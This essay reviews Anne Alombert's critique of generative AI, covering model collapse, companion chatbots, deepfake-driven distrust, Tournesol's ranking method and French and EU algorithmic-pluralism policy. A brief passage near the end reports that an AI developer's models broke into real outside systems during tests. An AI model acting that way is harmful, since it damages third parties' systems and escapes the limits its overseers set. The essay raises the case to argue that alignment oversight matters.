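Rare expressions can disappear when one model learns from another's output. Suppose an unusual expression appears in 1 per cent of texts, and a model reproduces this share exactly. If it writes 100 texts, the chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If the expression is missing, a second model that learns only from those texts, and only copies what it finds there, cannot recover it. With 1,000 texts, the chance of losing the expression falls to about 4 in 100,000, so large samples put only much rarer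 expressions at risk. But many operators restrict the model to the most likely words at each step, which can remove the expression however large the sample is.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested the process in a 2024 *Nature* article, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each of several successors on text produced by the model before it. The ninth-generation model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

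In the 2026 conversation, Alombert connects this article with the name "model autophagy disorder". The name comes from a separate paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, who chose it by analogy with mad cow disease. Working mainly with images, they found that quality or variety declines over successive generations of models unless each generation gets enough fresh, real data.

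Both experiments are now fairly old, and later work has shown that the outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep the original data. In the small example, if they keep all 100 original texts, including the one with the expression, and add 100 new ones, the expression still appears in half a per cent of the texts and can return. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the general effect for a simple statistical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error if the data accumulates. Developers also select the generated text they train on, for example by keeping only programs that run. Alombert's prediction that the cultural resources will soon run out therefore assumes that companies will be careless with data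 they have good reason to look after.

The effect on readers may be worse than the effect on models. Since 2022 Alombert has worried that generated content would drown out everything else, and she sees "AI slop", the popular name for poor content produced in bulk, as confirmation. Her examples include music platforms and a machine-learning conference that received a mass of generated submissions. The organisers used AI to review them, and some researchers got reviews quoting sentences that weren't in their papers. The conference case is a clear loss of meaning in her sense, since neither side could rely on the other having read anything. The music case is less clear. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully generated tracks a day, a third of all new uploads, but that they made up only about 0.5 per cent of listening. Slop can therefore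 fill a platform without drowning out other music, at least while the platform chooses not to recommend it.

### Companions as "anti-transitional objects"

The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott used the term "transitional object" for the blanket or teddy bear that a small child cannot sleep without. The child treats it as neither quite part of herself nor part of the outside world, and it comforts her while her mother is away. It helps her accept that her mother is a separate person, and in time she loses interest in it.

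Alombert thinks that virtual companions have the opposite effect, so she calls them anti-transitional objects. They are always available, ask for nothing and cannot leave, so the user never has to deal with someone who disagrees or isn't in the mood to listen. Because they say "I", the user takes them for another person when, like Narcissus, he is looking at his own reflection. She recalls that Eugenia Kuyda created the companion app Replika to imitate her best friend after he died, and sees this as a refusal to mourn.

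The comparison with Winnicott needs revising. A teddy bear is also always available and never argues, which is part of what makes it useful, so these traits alone can't be what makes a chatbot harmful. The more important difference is that children outgrow the bear, whereas a company that sells subscriptions would rather its customers didn't outgrow the companion. The chatbot also can't simply be a mirror of one user if, as Alombert herself says, its replies are averages of what everybody has written. And users can lose their companions. When Replika's makers removed its erotic role-play in 2023, many users grieved as they might have after a break-up.

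The evidence on loneliness is divided. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least briefly. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But the participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may use it more. Some users are also working out their own limits. Verdier told Alombert that he had overheard his 20-year-old daughter calling a man a real bastard for writing his break-up letter with ChatGPT.

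### Distrust

Alombert distinguishes disinformation (*désinformation*) from distrust (*défiance*). A person who falls for a fake video is a victim of disinformation, which is possible only because he is still willing to believe videos. If everyone learns that any text or recording might be generated, people may stop believing genuine ones too. She compares this with Kant's argument that if everybody lied, nobody would believe anyone, and lying itself would become impossible. General distrust would likewise protect people from deception, but it would also prevent them from exchanging anything.

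The distinction is useful because teaching people to spot fakes could reduce deception but increase distrust. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found a mild version of this effect in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made* (2024). Labeling a headline as AI-generated made readers less likely to believe it, whether or not it was accurate.

People can still decide which videos to believe by asking who sent them, as they have done with letters, since nobody can tell from the words alone whether a letter is honest. This takes more effort than believing their eyes. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested how much politicians gain by dismissing true stories as fake. They report that the tactic won back some support when people had read about a scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. They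 ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence, so video may have become easier to dismiss since then.

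## The book's politics of digital technologies and what became of it by 2026

Alombert blames artificial stupidity on near-monopolies, not on algorithms as such, so she does not conclude that people should give up algorithms. *Une autre IA est-elle possible ?*, an analysis published in December 2025 by the Belgian cooperative Smart, quotes her book's further argument that rejecting digital technologies would leave them in the hands of the most powerful.

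In the June 2026 conversation she published with colleagues, Alombert names three things that have to change besides people's habits: what the technology does, how its makers earn money, and the political aims behind it. She illustrates the first with a tool she helped develop, which automatically transcribes recordings so that a researcher can search for a word and jump to where it is spoken. A chatbot gives the same researcher a finished answer, often without sources. Both rely on machine learning, but the search tool leaves the researcher to listen and interpret. The researcher could also ask a chatbot to point to a source, so habits matter to some extent, but the chatbot's design makes it much easier to take the finished answer.

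The book's emphasis on ownership is harder to defend. Smart's article recommends Lumo, an assistant that the Swiss company Proton launched in July 2025. Lumo uses open-source language models, keeps no record of users' requests and is funded by subscriptions and Proton's other products. Proton's main shareholder is a foundation. But someone who asks Lumo to write a letter to a friend gets no more practice at writing than she would with ChatGPT. On Alombert's account of lost skill, changing the owner would not reduce that harm. She seems to accept this. When Lemoine asks whether AI could exist in a quite different form, she says she wants other algorithmic technologies, not another version of today's generative AI. Ownership matters more for her complaints about social networks, whose owners design recommendations to sell advertising.

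### How Tournesol turns judgements into recommendations

Alombert calls the alternatives contributive technologies, digital systems whose algorithms serve users' judgement, interpretation and deliberation. One of her main examples is Tournesol, a platform run by an association led by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang. It recommends YouTube videos based on what people think of them after watching, whereas commercial networks rely heavily on clicks and viewing time.

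A contributor picks two videos and marks on a scale which one she would recommend more widely and how strongly she prefers it. She can also judge them on separate criteria, such as reliability or the importance of the subject. In *Tournesol* (2021), the project's founding paper, Hoang and colleagues explain that the system calculates each criterion independently and that visitors can decide how much each one counts.

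*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) describes the six steps that turn these comparisons into a public score. The first two determine how much each person's vote counts. Anyone can open a hundred free email accounts, so the system gives full trust, a score of 1, only to people whose email comes from an organisation that controls who gets an address, such as the World Health Organization. Other people gain trust when trusted users vouch for them. A user can add at most four times her own trust to the system, however many fake accounts she vouches for.

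Unknown users' ratings still count. If 20 fully trusted people and 100 unknown ones rate a video publicly, the unknown users may together carry a weight of 2 plus a tenth of the trusted users' total of 20, or 4, so each of their ratings counts for 0.04.

The third step calculates each contributor's own score for every video she has compared. The method is related to chess ratings and can place A above C if she prefers A to B and B to C, even if she never compared A and C directly. Some people express strong preferences about everything, so the fourth step puts the scores on a common scale, using the hundred most active contributors with enough trust as the reference.

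In the fifth step, the system combines the contributors' scores by finding the value that about a fifth of the votes fall below, rather than the average. Suppose five people with equal votes all give one video 4 points, while three of them give another video 10 and two give it −2. The second video has the higher average, 5.2 against 4, but the first ranks higher because nobody dislikes it. The formula also pulls scores towards zero when few people have voted. The last step converts the result to a scale from −100 to 100, on which one fully trusted vote can directly move a video's score by at most about 10 points. Visitors see the recommendations on Tournesol's site, and a browser extension displays the scores on YouTube.

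By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos, so the average video had appeared in about eleven comparisons. Hoang's team used simulations to test how well the method resists hostile users. They did not systematically ask real users for feedback, and they offer no evidence that people who follow the recommendations end up better informed.

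Tournesol fits Alombert's ideas about judgement better than her ideas about singular expression. She expects it to promote original videos that few people have seen, and it can, because its rankings ignore view counts. But the rule that favours consensus would hold back a work that most viewers admire and a minority can't stand, which is how audiences have received many new styles of music and painting. Alombert (2024) suggests a way round this in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, where she imagines many competing recommenders with openly stated criteria, such as one based on the opinions of jazz musicians. People could then choose one that rewards daring work.

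Alombert's other examples include Wikipedia, Pol.is and Entourage. Wikipedia's contributors write, debate and correct articles under shared rules. In her February 2025 essay, she says this is why readers can trust the articles, although she grants that the encyclopedia has many problems. On Pol.is, people post proposals anonymously and vote on each other's, and the software picks out those that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Taiwan has used it for public consultations. Entourage puts volunteers in touch with isolated people who need help. Unlike a companion chatbot, it is useful only if two people then spend time together.

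### Algorithmic pluralism

Tournesol reaches only people who visit its site or install its extension. Algorithmic pluralism would require social networks to let users choose recommendation algorithms made by others. Alombert worked on this proposal with the Conseil national du numérique before publishing the book.

In her 2024 note, Alombert wants to "unbundle" social networks, on the model of French telecommunications. France Télécom controlled the copper lines into French homes until regulation forced it to open them to competitors, who could then sell their own services over them. Under her proposal, the platform would still host the posts, but a newspaper, a university or an association could decide how to rank them. In some cases they would pay for access, at prices that small organisations could afford.

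She answers the objection that people can already follow accounts with good taste by saying that platforms bury those posts among others the user never asked for. Another objection is that newcomers might copy the worst features of existing feeds, so she wants governments to penalise business models that exploit attention and data and to support public-interest ones. Her best argument is that platforms deny being publishers, which limits their responsibility for what users post, so they should not be allowed to impose an editorial line through their algorithms.

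The proposal soon appeared in official reports. The Conseil national du numérique contributed *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (2024) to the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on the future of news that had heard from Alombert and the economist Joëlle Toledano. In a press release about Alombert's note, the Conseil national du numérique (2024) called the changes legally achievable. Alombert reports that the consultation took up the idea in its final report.

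In September 2024 she signed *For Algorithmic Pluralism!* in Le Monde, along with the heads of Radio France and Arte and the president of the French telecoms regulator. The signatories asked for settings that let users adjust recommendation and moderation, and for third parties to have the right to offer such functions on the networks.

The National Assembly's inquiry into TikTok followed, and Miller (2025) presented its findings in *Les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs*. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the inquiry recommended making algorithmic pluralism an obligation under European Union law. In the Assembly's record, Miller calls the measure indispensable.

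In late 2026 the proposal was still only a recommendation. The closest rule in force is in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of their recommendation system that does not use a profile of the user, but they design that version themselves.

French politicians have meanwhile pursued other plans. In May, Midy (2026) proposed in *Proposition de loi visant à garantir le respect de l’expression pluraliste* that Arcom, the broadcasting and digital regulator, check whether social networks recommend a fair range of political opinion, as it does for television and radio. This would make platforms' feeds more balanced but would not let users choose their algorithm. In July, the Sénat's *Les zones grises de l’information* (2026), the report of an inquiry into online news, left algorithmic pluralism out of its thirteen main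 recommendations.

Parliament also worked on a bill to protect minors on social networks, which had begun as a ban for children under fifteen. Miller and Morin-Desailly (2026) reported on it in July in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire*. In her 2024 note, Alombert had asked whether the state should control citizens' habits before trying to limit the power of platforms.

Socialist deputies made a related point when they referred the law to the Constitutional Council, citing European guidelines that call for safety by design and list engagement-based recommendation as a risk (Assemblée nationale, 2026). Miller had included algorithmic pluralism among the measures that depend on EU law, which may help explain why France did not adopt it alone. Alombert has continued to discuss the subject, including in March 2026, when the Digital Writing Research Laboratory invited her to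 Montreal to talk about her book.

### Users, labour and money

A right to choose an algorithm may change little if most people keep the default. Smart's article mentions Hugues Bersini, a computer scientist in Brussels who urges his students to return to simpler algorithms they can understand. He admits that most choose generative software anyway. The Le Monde article that Alombert signed blames large firms for blocking the alternatives. That explanation is plausible for Tournesol, since YouTube decides what its viewers see first, but it doesn't explain why most of Bersini's students chose generative software when they were free to choose something else.

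The main resource a system like Tournesol needs is human labour. Hoang and colleagues calculated the scores on a small server with a four-core processor, but people had to supply the judgements. At about 5.4 comparisons per video, a million videos would require 5.4 million comparisons. A recommender doesn't have to cover every video, though. Someone who watches ten videos a day sees 3,650 in a year, roughly a tenth of the number Tournesol had already scored.

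In their 2024 book, *Le capital que je ne suis pas !*, Alombert and the economist Gaël Giraud suggested that large generative-AI companies pay into a common fund for such projects, because they trained their models on other people's writing. The fund would operate democratically and finance good content, contributive platforms and collaborative algorithms. No one would have to work out what a company owes each author, though an author who wants payment for her own book might not be satisfied. In the 2026 conversation, Alombert also mentions the economist Daron Acemoglu's proposal to tax the advertising revenue of large platforms.

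The Sénat inquiry also proposed a fund, but for the press and financed by fines that Arcom and the data protection authority impose. Companies would pay for breaking rules, not for using other people's work, so the fund would get no new money if they all obeyed the law.

### Chatbots and schools

The 2025 book proposes some harsher measures for generative AI. According to Smart, Alombert suggests banning some systems and imposing economic sanctions on the companies that dominate algorithms. She also thinks public-interest research on AI should leave generative AI aside, because generative AI does harm and competing with the giants is futile.

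In the 2026 conversation she leaves more room for it. She recommends small, specialised models that run locally on controlled data and automate only tasks that people have collectively agreed to automate. Small models are probably good enough for transcribing speech or sorting documents, but may not be for harder work such as the new mathematics of autumn 2026, which came from OpenAI rather than from a specialised program running locally.

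Small models also often depend on large ones. Lemoine describes distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, so a few companies might still have to build the large ones first. Alombert doesn't reply to this directly, but her condition that people should decide together what to automate is a partial answer, since they might decide to do without some things that only large models can do.

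The Digital Services Act bans deceptive interfaces, such as hidden cancel buttons. In the same conversation, Alombert also proposes treating a chatbot's "I" as a deceptive interface, because it encourages users to become attached to a product. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but she thinks the warning comes too late once the chatbot has said "I". She cites no experiment showing that "I" increases attachment. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of users a version that never speaks in the first person and comparing how attached the two halves are after a few months.

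The law is another obstacle. The ban applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, and a chatbot's private answers don't clearly fit that description. The senators want the European Commission to impose all the duties of very large platforms on AI platforms. That would make Alombert's idea easier to apply, although the senators were concerned with disinformation.

She also wants users to have a right to adjust chatbots, for example to see sources by default or choose how the chatbot talks to them. Several companies already offer such settings, but a legal right would stop them from withdrawing the settings later. She is also interested in a much broader idea from the philosopher Hunyadi, whose *Déclaration universelle des droits de l’esprit humain* proposes declaring the human mind a common heritage of humanity, as the United Nations did with the deep seabed in 1982.

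Alombert would have teachers assess how singular and how collective a piece of work is, instead of how well each student does on standard exercises. She reasons that nobody can automate what is singular and collective, so students would have less reason to use ChatGPT. This is optimistic, because a student can give a chatbot her own notes and memories and hand in something that looks personal, and a group can use a chatbot as easily as one person can. Teachers would have to follow the work as it develops or question students about it afterwards.

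The proposal is also in some tension with her view that children must learn to count on their fingers and write out multiplications before they use a calculator, because they usually learn these skills through individual, standard exercises.

### Digital minds and alignment

Alombert thinks warnings about AI often start from the wrong problem. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. In her 2025 essay, Alombert connects the fear of "digital minds" in the letter with Kurzweil's predictions of superintelligence, and considers both a distraction.

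This is only partly fair to the letter. It warns of digital minds that nobody can control, and of nonhuman minds that might replace us. But it also asks whether we should let machines flood people with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and it says that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Alombert shares all these concerns.

She objects more strongly to how companies talk about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on intended goals and values. In the 2026 conversation, Verdier mentions Anthropic's "constitutional AI" and takes it to mean that the company aligns its models with the US Constitution. Anthropic actually wrote the constitution itself, which makes Alombert's answer more apt. She agrees that AI systems should follow moral values, but says people first need to agree collectively on what those values are.

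Even a chatbot that follows its maker's values perfectly might be one teenagers should not have. Alombert points out that pharmaceutical companies study side effects before they sell a drug widely, and asks why digital companies don't do the same.

However, a system can behave dangerously without having a mind. Anthropic reported in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. For the owners of those systems, it makes no difference whether the models were thinking or only calculating. Public ownership would not remove this danger, because even if citizens voted on a national model's goals, engineers would still have to make sure that it pursued them and stayed within its limits.

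Alombert asks who should choose a system's goals and whether to release it at all, while alignment researchers study whether it will pursue the goals chosen for it. Her comparison with medicines allows for both questions, since a regulator has to know what a drug does before deciding who may take it.
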